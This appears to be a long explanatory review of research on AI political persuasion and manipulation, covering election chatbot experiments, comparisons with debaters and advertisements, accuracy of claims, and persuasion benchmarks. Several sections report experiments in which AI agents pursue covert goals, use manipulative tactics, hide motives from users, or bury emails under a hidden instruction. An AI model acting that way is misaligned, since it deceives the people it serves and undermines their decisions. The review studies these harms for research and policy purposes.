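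The reply-picking method is simple enough for others to copy. The researchers trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the predicting model chose one. This made an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, a small model by current standards, about as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o. A campaign or a foreign government would therefore not need a leading company's best model, and could avoid that company's safeguards.

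Giving the models personal information about participants never increased persuasion by more than 1 point, much less than public debate about "microtargeting" would suggest. The models received each participant's starting opinion and reasons, and in some versions nine further facts such as age and party. But an assistant with months of someone's conversations in its memory would have far more information, and nobody has run that experiment at this scale.

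Psychological techniques also did poorly. The researchers tried eight sets of instructions, including ones to tell stories, appeal to the listener's moral values, or use deep canvassing, in which a campaigner draws out a voter's own experiences. The instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. Combining the best model, training and instructions would move people by an estimated 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26.1 points.

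### Choosing a candidate

Voters usually know more about a presidential candidate than about a single policy question, and they may be harder to persuade about the candidate. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested this before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned each participant a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates. Participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

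The main results compare people who talked to opposing chatbots, so they combine the effects of both chatbots. They are not directly comparable with effects measured against a neutral control group.

| | United States | Canada | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,306 | 1,530 | 2,118 |
| Candidates | Harris, Trump | Carney, Poilievre | Trzaskowski, Nawrocki |
| Gap in candidate preference (0–100 scale) | 2.9 | 10.0 | 9.9 |
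| The same gap when the chatbots had to avoid facts | not tested | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| Gap in share intending to vote for the first candidate (percentage points) | 3.1 | 8.4 | 9.5 |
| Gap in share intending to vote for the second candidate (percentage points) | 2.2 | 9.8 | 6.3 |

The American effect was less than a third the size of either of the other two, perhaps because few Americans had much left to learn about Donald Trump. Even so, Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the realistic effect of political advertising on vote choice at under one percentage point.

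Lin and colleagues found the largest effects on a less familiar question, a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, in an experiment with about 500 people. Among those without strong views, support differed by 23 points between people who talked to a chatbot arguing for the measure and people who talked to one arguing against it. Among strong opponents, a chatbot arguing for the measure raised support by 15 points compared with the control group. A referendum on the pension age might fall between familiar and less familiar questions, since people know their own working lives well but may never have thought about actuarial forecasts.

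Barring the model from using facts cut its persuasive effect by more than half in Canada and by more than three quarters in Poland. Removing personalisation in Poland made no clear difference. Both results agree with the *Science* experiments, though a ban on facts could also make a model argue worse in other ways.

### Against campaign advertisements

A persuasive AI offers a campaign nothing new if a good advertisement works just as well. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared AI with advertisements in two experiments with 19,145 Americans. The issues were a $15 federal minimum wage and lower, in-state college fees for immigrants without legal status. The results here are true percentage-point effects, because the researchers counted how many people supported each policy. The control group watched an unrelated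 video or, in some cases, saw a blank page.

In the first experiment, in August 2025, a 30–60 second video advertisement raised support for the immigration policy by 13.5 percentage points, while conversations with four models raised it by an average of 20.3 points. On the minimum wage, the models increased opposition by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an advertisement. The second comparison is weaker because the video failed to display, and Chen and colleagues instead estimated its effect from an earlier study, adjusting for differences between the two groups of participants.

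The models also had more time to persuade people. A typical conversation contained 614 words from the chatbot, far more than fits into a one-minute video. The experiment therefore compares two things a campaign might buy, and does not show that an AI is more persuasive per word or per minute.

A second experiment, in November 2025, tested newer models and had each argue against the participant's existing view. The effects were roughly twice as large when the model argued for the policy, which is the Democratic position on both issues.

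| Model | Towards the Democratic position | Towards the Republican position |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 | 11.8 |
| GPT-5 | 20.9 | 11.9 |
| Gemini 3 | 20.7 | 9.5 |
| Grok 4 | 16.9 | 7.9 |

The two columns of this table describe different people, so the gap between them may not mean that the models argue better for the left. The people a model pushed towards the Democratic position began as opponents of the policy, and those it pushed towards the Republican position began as supporters. Chen and colleagues suggest that the opponents may have held their views less firmly, that the online panel may have attracted unusually open-minded conservatives, or that the pattern may be specific to these two issues. To separate these explanations, an experiment would need more issues, including some on which the Republican position is to support a change.

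### Against debaters and canvassers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared how persuasive AI and skilled people were when both communicated by text. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants, who did not know whether a person or a model was writing to them. The first three experiments concerned ten British policy questions. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

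The human persuaders had an incentive to try hard, since the best performers could win £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. The debaters chose the issues and were paid to research them for about eight hours. The canvassers came from a fundraising firm, and the median canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations in their career.

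| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The debaters used more facts afterwards, but they improved by only 1 point, which was within sampling noise. No individual persuader reliably beat the AI. Among participants who initially opposed the stance, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to one of the human groups.

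Debaters had averaged 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds to write each one, while the AI had averaged 294 words and replied in less than a second. To find out where the AI's advantage came from, the researchers added a condition in which it had to wait about 92 seconds before each reply and keep its messages to roughly the debaters' length. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of less than 2 points either way.

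The slower AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. Participants rated its arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less, but their ratings of its warmth fell only about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect any difference between AI and people.

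This makes the volume of information the best explanation, but the experiment changed speed and length together and did not vary the number of claims separately. The platform also blocked pasting and stopped people from typing while they waited for a reply. A campaign volunteer who could paste in prepared paragraphs might close some of the gap.

The American benchmark gives another reason for caution, because supplying more facts was evidently not the best approach for every model. Chen and colleagues used the same fact-based instructions as the *Science* experiments and found no overall gain. The instructions seemed to help Claude and Grok, but GPT-5 moved people by 11.0 percentage points with them and 20.4 without. Conversations that relied more on named sources and numbers did not produce larger shifts, but those that urged the participant to do something, such as sign a petition, did.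 The urging may not have caused those larger shifts, since a model may suggest a petition only once someone has begun to agree.

The fourth experiment measured donations, because people can express an opinion in a survey without giving anything up. After a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The researchers told Claude to explain what individual donations achieve. People gave about 7p more than the control group after talking to a canvasser and 21p more after talking to Claude. This shows that the effect can extend to behaviour, at least for a small sum that people had only just received. It is weaker evidence about voting, which is secret, involves no money and often reflects years of loyalty to a party.

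### Why an earlier review found AI and people equal

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. The estimated difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the AI's favour, which could easily be due to chance.

The review's search ended in May 2025, and five of its 12 comparisons used older models, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Seven tested a single written message, so the model could not answer objections or keep adding facts. If AI's advantage comes from the volume of facts it can present, a 200-word message removes most of that advantage.

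The results behind the average also varied a lot, and about three quarters of that variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than sampling noise. When Hölbling and colleagues analysed the model, format and topic together, conversations favoured AI by about half a standard deviation more than single messages did. But that analysis fitted five factors to 12 results, and they warn that it may reflect quirks of these particular studies.

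Format can't fully explain the review's result, because nearly half the participants came from one study that compared conversations with an older Claude model to campaign advertisements and found no significant difference. When Chen and colleagues ran a similar comparison with newer models, the models were more persuasive. The review therefore accurately describes older systems, mostly writing short messages, but is a poor guide to current systems in conversation.

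### How much of the effect lasts

The effects fade over time. In the *Science* experiments, 36–42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month.

Lin and colleagues contacted their American participants again more than a month later. People whose preference had moved during the chat still showed about a third of that movement. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate, which is based on each person's own change, is only correlational. In a direct comparison of the two groups, the remaining gap was an estimated 26% of the original, too small to distinguish from zero with the number of people who returned.

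The longest follow-up comes from the experiments with debaters and canvassers. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 participants rated the policies again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

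A conversation in the week before an autumn referendum could have almost its full effect on the vote, while the effect of one in spring would have mostly faded. Campaigners could try to renew the effect with repeated conversations, but these may work less well each time. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) used a quiz in which persuaders argued for right or wrong answers. The AI became less persuasive over repeated interactions, while human persuaders did not.

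### The attention that experiments provide

All these results describe how a conversation affects someone who has it. The experiments can't show how many people would have one, because the researchers recruited and paid the participants. In the debater experiments, the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

The effect on a national vote depends heavily on how many voters use the chatbot. If 2% of voters talk to a persuasive chatbot just before the pension referendum and each moves by 12.9 points, average agreement across the country rises by about 0.26 points. If 40% do, it rises by about 5 points. The controlled experiments measure only the 12.9-point shift, so estimating the national effect also requires field experiments and estimates of cost per voter.

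Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that people are also unusually easy to persuade in the laboratory. Participants volunteer their attention, probably don't hold their views very strongly, and trust the AI by default. They stayed for seven turns when two would have earned the same fee, which suggests some real interest, but they had already chosen to take a survey.

Trust in a chatbot may be harder to keep during a campaign. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less able to correct people's economic misconceptions when they perceived it as politically biased. The "no" campaign in the pension referendum would have an incentive to call a "yes" chatbot biased, and its own advertisements and chatbots would be competing for the same voters.

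The experiments apply more closely to assistants that people already consult every day, but only if someone has instructed or trained the assistant to take a side.

### Many facts, some of them false

The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In the *Science* experiments, a model with web access rated 466,769 claims and judged 81% of them accurate. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to argue with facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. That version was also about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than its predecessor. In the most persuasive combination, conversations averaged 22.5 claims, of which about seven (30%) were false or misleading.

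The models' persuasiveness does not seem to depend on the falsehoods. When the researchers told a Llama model to invent information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. Training on successful conversations made open models more accurate without making them less persuasive. So a developer could probably remove many of the models' errors and keep most of their persuasive effect. The errors seem to be a by-product of pushing a model to make more claims than it can support.

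In all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, chatbots supporting the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims than those supporting the opponent. Twelve other models showed the same pattern when they wrote opening arguments for Trump and Harris. A politically balanced panel of 801 Americans tended to agree with the AI fact-checker's ratings. However, some of those ratings confuse bias with falsehood. The checker gave one passage praising Harris 0 out of 100 because it was subjective and one-sided.

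There is a good case that this kind of persuasion isn't manipulation. The models were most persuasive when they offered reasons and evidence, which participants could question or reject. Emotional and psychological techniques, which people usually have in mind when they worry about manipulation, worked less well. Someone who learns 20 accurate facts about pensions from such a conversation is better informed.

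But people can reject a bad reason only if they have a fair chance of recognising it. In the debater experiments, the AI made about six claims in each reply, and the conversation ended if the participant did nothing for four minutes, which is too little time to check six claims. Participants did not spot false claims by instinct either. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

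Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations for why a large number of claims is persuasive, but their data cannot distinguish between them. Each claim may add a little weight. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. Or people may treat the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. The first two explanations are compatible with rational persuasion if the claims are true. The third would exploit a mental shortcut, and a model that relied on it would be manipulating people even if every claim were true.

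The follow-up provides weak evidence against the third explanation. Opinions that people form without much thought tend to fade faster, but the AI's effect kept at least as large a share of its original size as the human persuaders' effect did. The evidence is weak because so little of either effect remained.

David Rand, a senior author on both the *Science* and the election studies, said in a report carried by The Good Men Project that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission". Voters generally expect such omissions from someone who is openly campaigning, but have less reason to expect them from an assistant that presents itself as neutral.

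The false claims are the clearer case of manipulation. The model may have no intention to deceive, but its operator can measure how often it is wrong. If the operator knows that a setting produces seven false claims per conversation, and uses it because it wins votes, the operator is changing people's minds with evidence that they cannot check and that the operator knows is unreliable. That fits the definition of manipulation as weakening a person's ability to reason. If the same chatbot made accurate claims, gave sources and left people time to read them, it would be much closer to ordinary campaigning, even if it changed as many votes.

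## Controlled experiments on manipulation and hidden aims

In most persuasion experiments, an AI argues for one side and is most persuasive when it supplies many facts. Other researchers have given an AI an aim that it hides from the user, told it to use manipulative techniques, or put a political slant into a tool that people don't think of as persuasive. These experiments come closer to testing manipulation, though ordinary argument can still explain part of their results.

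### Google DeepMind's nine studies

Akbulut and colleagues published the largest of these experiments in March 2026. Its nine studies cover public policy, finance and health in each of the UK, the US and India, with 10,101 participants in total. The model was Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

Each participant rated a choice from 0 to 100, learned more about it and rated it again. Chance decided how they learned more.

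| Group | What participants saw |
|---|---|
| Explicit steering | Gemini with a covert goal and instructions to use particular manipulative techniques |
| Non-explicit steering | Gemini with a covert goal and instructions not to deceive or invent information |
| Control | Six information cards and no AI |

The cards were one-sided too, so the results show only what a conversation adds to a slanted leaflet.

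In the policy studies, British participants considered tax breaks for private schools, high-speed rail or police use of live facial recognition. Americans considered public broadcasting, work requirements for Medicaid (health insurance for people on low incomes) or facial recognition. Indians considered farm subsidies, a national minimum wage or the employment status of gig workers. Gemini argued for or against the policy over at least five exchanges.

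Akbulut and colleagues measured changes in belief in two ways. People who began on the opposite side "flipped" if they crossed the midpoint of the scale. The rest "strengthened" their belief if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. Participants could then sign a petition and donate some of a bonus (£3, $3 or ₹180) to a campaign group. The researchers had invented the groups, but participants learned this only afterwards.

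These are the policy results for all three countries together:

| Outcome | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped to the other side | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Strengthened their belief | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Signed the petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Gave money | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The effect was smaller for actions that required more of people. Compared with the cards, a conversation made people 14–18 percentage points more likely to change sides and 5–7 points more likely to sign. The difference in donations could be due to chance.

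Akbulut and colleagues mainly report odds ratios, which are easy to misread as ratios of shares. The share of people who flipped was 49% with explicit steering and 31% with the cards, or about 1.6 times as high, while the odds of flipping were 2.10 times as high.

Gemini had more influence over financial choices. Participants divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. Of those who began with one fund, 62–65% switched to the other when Gemini favoured it, compared with 35% after reading cards. Participants were also more likely to stake a real bonus on their choice after using Gemini.

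With health supplements, explicit steering flipped 55% of people, the cards 46% and non-explicit steering 41%. Participants found the health chatbot repetitive and not very knowledgeable, perhaps because Gemini's safeguards made it cautious. The health cards also looked like reviews from ordinary users, which may have made them unusually persuasive. The policy and finance results show that a covert goal can matter even when the model isn't told to manipulate, which a test of Gemini on health alone could have missed.

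### Why more manipulation did not mean more influence

To measure propensity, the researchers had another language model check each of Gemini's policy replies for eight manipulative techniques. These included appeals to fear or guilt, blaming an out-group, false urgency, and casting doubt on the people and institutions around the user. At least one technique appeared in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering.

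Gemini used these techniques more than three times as often when told to, but it flipped almost the same share of people (49% against 46%, a difference that could easily be due to chance). How often it used the techniques was not a reliable guide to how well they worked. It sometimes mattered, though, since telling Gemini to use them strengthened the financial choices of more people and had more effect on health choices.

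Individual techniques also had mixed results. People changed their minds less often in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more often in those where it blamed an out-group or cast doubt on other sources. Akbulut and colleagues found no clear link between any technique and petitions or donations. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have used guilt when someone was already resisting, which would make guilt look less effective than it is.

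The simplest explanation is that both versions of Gemini persuaded people mostly with ordinary arguments. This would fit the *Science* experiments, where facts persuaded people better than psychological techniques did. If this explanation is right, a count of manipulative phrases can't predict how a vote will shift, though it is still a useful measure of process harm.

Even the count of manipulative replies is uncertain, because the model that checked them was about 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on a set of difficult ones. When the researchers replaced the human participants with simulated ones, the shares of manipulative replies more than doubled, to 64.5% and 22.3%. A developer that relied on simulated users would therefore have reported much higher rates for the model being tested.

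### Why one country's results cannot stand in for another's

Akbulut and colleagues chart the national rates without printing the figures, but their statistical tests show how the countries compare on public policy:

| | UK | US | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in the policy studies | 1,217 | 1,362 | 1,024 |
| Participants in all studies | 3,590 | 3,749 | 2,762 |
| Strengthened their belief | Middle | Most often | Least often |
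| Flipped | Similar to India | Different from both | Similar to the UK |
| Signed the petition | Similar to the US | Similar to the UK | Most often |
| Gave money | Least often | Middle | Most often |

Indian participants strengthened their beliefs less than the others but were more willing to act. If India had relied on the British results, it would have overestimated how much beliefs strengthened and underestimated willingness to act. Across all three subjects, results in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. Results in the UK and the US also differed from each other on three of the four policy measures.

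These tests do not show that AI is more persuasive in one country than in another, because they combine all three groups in each country, including the people who only read cards. Indian participants may be more willing to sign petitions, whatever they read. The policies, the campaign groups and the value of the bonus also varied between countries.

That is a stronger reason not to borrow another country's result, because the effect of AI in each country remains unknown. To measure it, a government would have to compare AI users with a control group from its own population, on its own policy questions. It could do this fairly easily, since *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's summary of the work, announced the public release of the materials needed to repeat the studies. King also cautions that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict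 behaviour outside it. The participants came from crowd-working platforms, so even a national sample recruited this way might not resemble the electorate.

### Hidden aims in personal decisions

Gemini's covert goals were fairly harmless, since a reasonable person could choose either fund or either side of a policy. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave agents aims that were plainly bad for the user. The 233 participants made hypothetical decisions about purchases or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones, such as buying a product that didn't exist or responding to a conflict with self-blame.

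Participants rated the options before and after talking to one of three agents. The first was neutral and tried to help. The second had a hidden incentive to promote a harmful option, and the third had the same kind of incentive plus a set of established psychological tactics.

| | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a harmful option: financial | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
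| Switched to a harmful option: emotional | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Switched to the best option: financial | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Switched to the best option: emotional | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| Mentioned signs of a hidden motive: financial | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Mentioned signs of a hidden motive: emotional | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different financial figures (62.3% for the agent with a hidden aim and 35.8% for the neutral agent), but the gap is large either way.

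Here too, manipulative tactics led to few additional harmful choices, and in the financial scenarios they may even have made the agent easier to catch. An operator who wants to mislead people would not need expertise in psychology, because the model can find its own methods when given a one-sentence goal.

Most people noticed nothing suspicious. Between 76% and 87% of those who talked to a manipulative agent described it as helpful. But the researchers did not ask directly about hidden motives, so some people may have had doubts they didn't mention.

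The choices were hypothetical, and people may take more care with their own money. Many people who used the neutral agent also moved to a harmful financial option, without any manipulation. The experiment didn't include a political question, but personal and political advice can overlap. A roofer who asks an assistant whether he can afford to retire at 65 is also learning something about the pension referendum, and he probably won't be alert to campaigning.

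### Slanted chatbots and writing tools

*Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) randomly assigned Democrats and Republicans a chatbot with a liberal slant, a conservative slant or no slant, without mentioning bias to them. Participants used it while forming opinions on political topics and dividing up a budget, and the slanted chatbots influenced their decisions. The researchers chose little-known topics so that participants would have few fixed opinions. This probably made them easier to influence than they would be on abortion or gun control, but asking about unfamiliar topics also resembles real use, since people often consult assistants about them.

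A writing assistant can influence someone without holding a conversation. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early experiment by Maurice Jakesch, who asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested text either for or against social media. They were twice as likely as people who wrote alone to write a paragraph that agreed with the assistant, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held the same opinion.

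*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026) extended this work in two experiments with 2,582 people. As participants wrote about an issue, an AI assistant offered to complete their sentences with text that favoured one side. The issues included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

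Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that participants' opinions moved towards the assistant's side by about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, an eighth of the full range. Most participants thought the suggestions reasonable and noticed neither the bias nor the change in their own views.

The suggestions also had more effect than reading someone else's arguments, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*. The researchers attribute this to users writing the biased view themselves, since people tend to adjust their attitudes to match what they have written. This can't be the whole explanation, because opinions moved even among people who did not accept the suggested text. Seeing one side's arguments while writing may be enough to shift opinions.

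The researchers deliberately gave these assistants a strong bias. Commercial models have milder slants when they edit people's posts, and nobody has shown that these slants change the writer's opinion as much. If they change it at all, the network model described earlier omits this effect, because its edits directly affect only a post's readers.

### When warnings help

In the *Science Advances* experiments, warning people beforehand that the assistant might be biased did not meaningfully reduce the shift in their opinions, and neither did explaining the bias afterwards.

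A more specific warning had much better results in an October 2026 experiment with 488 Americans. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had people seek advice from an agent that was secretly trying to lead them towards a harmful belief. For example, if someone asked about managing money, the agent might nudge them towards risky decisions. They adapted the agent from one in *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), an earlier study of hidden incentives in everyday advice.

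After the agent's third reply, about half of the participants saw a notice that it could be manipulative. From then on, a small label marked each manipulative reply as emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Clicking on the reply highlighted the manipulative phrase, named the tactic and described the agent's hidden incentive. Participants who had these labels moved 78% less towards the agent's aim than those who did not.

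Several differences between the two kinds of warning could explain the contrast. The labels pointed to particular words and gave a motive for them, whereas people given a general warning had to watch for bias they might not recognise. The labels also appeared during the conversation. But the tasks differed too, and no experiment has compared both kinds of warning in the same setting.

A bigger problem is that the labels relied on inside information. The researchers made the agent choose its tactic and incentive before writing each reply, and the interface displayed those choices. An outsider would have to infer them from the text. When two of the researchers tried this on 100 replies, they agreed with each other only moderately, and an AI classifier's agreement with them was barely above chance. At present, the most effective warnings require the cooperation of whoever runs the manipulative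 system.

Because every participant talked to a manipulative agent, the experiment can't show whether similar labels would make people reject good advice if they were wrongly attached to an honest assistant.

### Which models agree to persuade

Developers can also train a model to refuse. In August 2025, the research organisation FAR.AI released a test of whether models would try to persuade people on topics from the trivial (cake is better than pie) to the criminal (joining a terrorist group). Leading models almost always refused direct requests for help with a crime, but many would try to persuade another person to commit it. Even the most cautious model tested tried about a quarter of the time.

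In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in February with newer models. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 now attempted almost none of the clearly harmful requests. Google's Gemini 3 Pro attempted nearly all of them, up from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Progress was much smaller on topics closer to politics. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused to argue for conspiracy theories or for undermining human control of AI only 15–20% of the time, up from almost never. Political persuasion is harder to prohibit than recruitment for terrorism, because the same request could come from a propagandist or from a student preparing for a debate.

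Gemini 3 Pro's score also depended on how long it was set to reason before answering. It attempted about 90% of the harmful requests when set to reason briefly and about 25% when set to reason at length. This setting made no difference for GPT-5.1 and Claude. Rates rose and fell across successive Gemini releases without a clear trend, so a good result for one version is weak evidence about the next.

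These experiments measure models' willingness to write such messages. The researchers could not ethically test whether the messages would radicalise anyone. Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro acknowledged that the model used manipulative techniques more than earlier ones did, but said there was no evidence that it had become better at changing minds. Kowal and colleagues question this conclusion, pointing out that the average odds of changing someone's belief had roughly doubled since Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google's study had too few participants to tell whether the increase was real, but that does not show there was none.

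### What a persuasion score measures

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use automated tests, many of which have the model try to persuade another AI. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, October 2026) compares the results of nine methods on the same fifteen models to check whether such tests agree.

In one task, the model tries to talk a simulated person into eating less meat. In another, it rewrites a text to be more persuasive. The manipulative tasks include playing a con artist who asks for a donation, tricking someone into saying a secret codeword, and writing misleading evidence for a false claim.

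Dementaviciute and colleagues ranked the models on each method and compared the rankings. The average correlation between rankings was only 0.25 among the eight methods that gave consistent results when repeated. Seven models came first on at least one of the nine methods.

The little agreement between the tests came mostly from small models, which usually ranked near the bottom. The average correlation was 0.35 for the ten smaller models and 0.00 for the five most advanced. Regulators worry most about advanced models and would want to rely on tests of them, but those are the models for which the choice of test matters most.

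Refusals explain part of the disagreement. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 ranked in the top two on four of the five reliable tests of honest persuasion, but in the bottom two on all three reliable tests of manipulation. It had refused every codeword game and nearly every request to play a con artist. Most methods don't distinguish refusing from failing, and the researchers scored both as zero. When they excluded refusals, the average correlation rose to 0.34.

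Some refusals are harder to detect. When asked to support a false claim, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs. When it did argue for the falsehood, it convinced the simulated reader 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. A simple calculation shows how these two facts combine into a misleading score:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Hypothetical compliant model |
|---|---|---|
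| Supports the false claim | 36% | 88% |
| Succeeds when it does so | 91% | 63% |
| Approximate overall score | 33% | 55% |

A model that is better at manipulation can score lower on a test because it refuses more often. Whether a low score is reassuring depends on who controls the model. Refusals protect the users of an ordinary assistant, at least until someone finds a prompt that avoids them. They offer less protection against a foreign government that can download an open model and train the refusals away. An assessor considering that threat needs to know how well the model manipulates when it does not refuse, which developers can measure by testing it before its final safety training.

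Most of the disagreement remained without refusals, so they are not the only problem. General ability also affects the rankings. Scores on one test, which asks models to argue for opinions on social issues, had a correlation of 0.90 with general knowledge and instruction-following, so the test may measure little about persuasion that an ordinary capability test would not.

The comparison is limited because seven of the nine methods used a simulated person, always played by the same small OpenAI model, and people may respond differently. Fifteen models and nine methods are also enough to show disagreement but too few to explain it fully. Still, a buyer or regulator who sees a low manipulation score should ask what task the model had, what its instructions were and how the test counted refusals. Dementaviciute and colleagues recommend several tasks that match the risk in question, with refusals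 reported separately.

None of the nine methods measures whether a model manipulates people without being told to persuade. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested what might lead a model to do so by varying its instructions, its rewards and how much it stood to gain from manipulation. The study ran six models through 13,590 scenarios in six settings. Across the first five settings, the models' rankings had an average correlation of only 0.055. The model that manipulated most in a debate manipulated least when answering a buyer's questions about a product.

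The sixth setting resembles work that an official might give to an assistant. The model sorted 20 emails for a manager and was given a hidden instruction that messages on a certain topic counted against its performance. When the wording permitted manipulation, four of the six models buried messages on that topic over 25 percentage points more often than other messages. The Claude model almost never did. A ministry choosing an assistant to sort letters about pensions would learn more from this test than from one about a con artist, because the danger is that a complaint never reaches the minister.

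## Field experiments and the problem of reaching people

The political scientist John Zaller argued in 1992 that persuasion takes two steps: a person must first receive a message, and can then accept or reject it. Experiments that pay people to talk to an AI measure only the second step.

Multiplying the laboratory result by the share of voters a message would reach overestimates the national effect if the people who are easiest to persuade are also the hardest to reach. They may well be, because people who follow politics closely see most political messages but tend to hold firm views.

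Suppose a fifth of voters follow the pension debate closely. Half of them would talk to a campaign's chatbot, and it would change the minds of 2% of those who did. Only 5% of the other voters would talk to it, but it would change the minds of 15% of those who did. In an experiment that paid a cross-section of voters to talk to the chatbot, 12.4% would change their minds. Without payment, 14% of voters would talk to it. Multiplying these two percentages suggests that the chatbot would change the minds of 1.7% of voters, but the true figure is 0.8%.

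### What a conversation costs

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost of changing a vote, including both reaching people and persuading them. It starts with two survey experiments on how persuasive chatbots are when people pay attention.

The first, in December 2024, had 5,198 American participants. Some talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet about letting immigrants without legal status pay the lower, in-state college tuition. Others watched a three-minute video in which a teacher explained why he supported the policy, and a control group watched an unrelated video. The conversation raised support by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and the teacher's video raised it by 0.35. Five weeks later, among the 3,412 people who answered again, the effects were 0.21 and 0.20. The chatbot told some participants that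 it was human and others that it was an AI, which made no detectable difference.

The second experiment, with 5,267 people, used a newer Claude model and replaced the long video with 30–60 second campaign advertisements. It covered college fees, the minimum wage and transgender people's use of public restrooms. The chatbot again had no consistent advantage, and the advertisements did slightly better on the five-point scale.

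To compare costs, Chen and colleagues used the effect that remained after about a month, when both methods still raised support for the college policy by about 5 percentage points. They asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the experimental effect would remain on YouTube, where people pay less attention to an advertisement than they do in a survey. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. Chen and colleagues chose 1%, which reduces the effect to 0.05 percentage points, or one extra supporter for every 2,000 views. At $50 per 1,000 views, each extra supporter costs $100.

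A chatbot needs people who are willing to talk to it. The researchers advertised for them on Meta's platforms, first offering no payment and then a $1 reward. They also priced recruitment through Prolific, a site where people take surveys for money.

| Method | Cost of each view or conversation | Assumed effect (percentage points) | Cost per extra vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
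| Chatbot, unpaid users from Meta | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, paid users from Meta | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific participants | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

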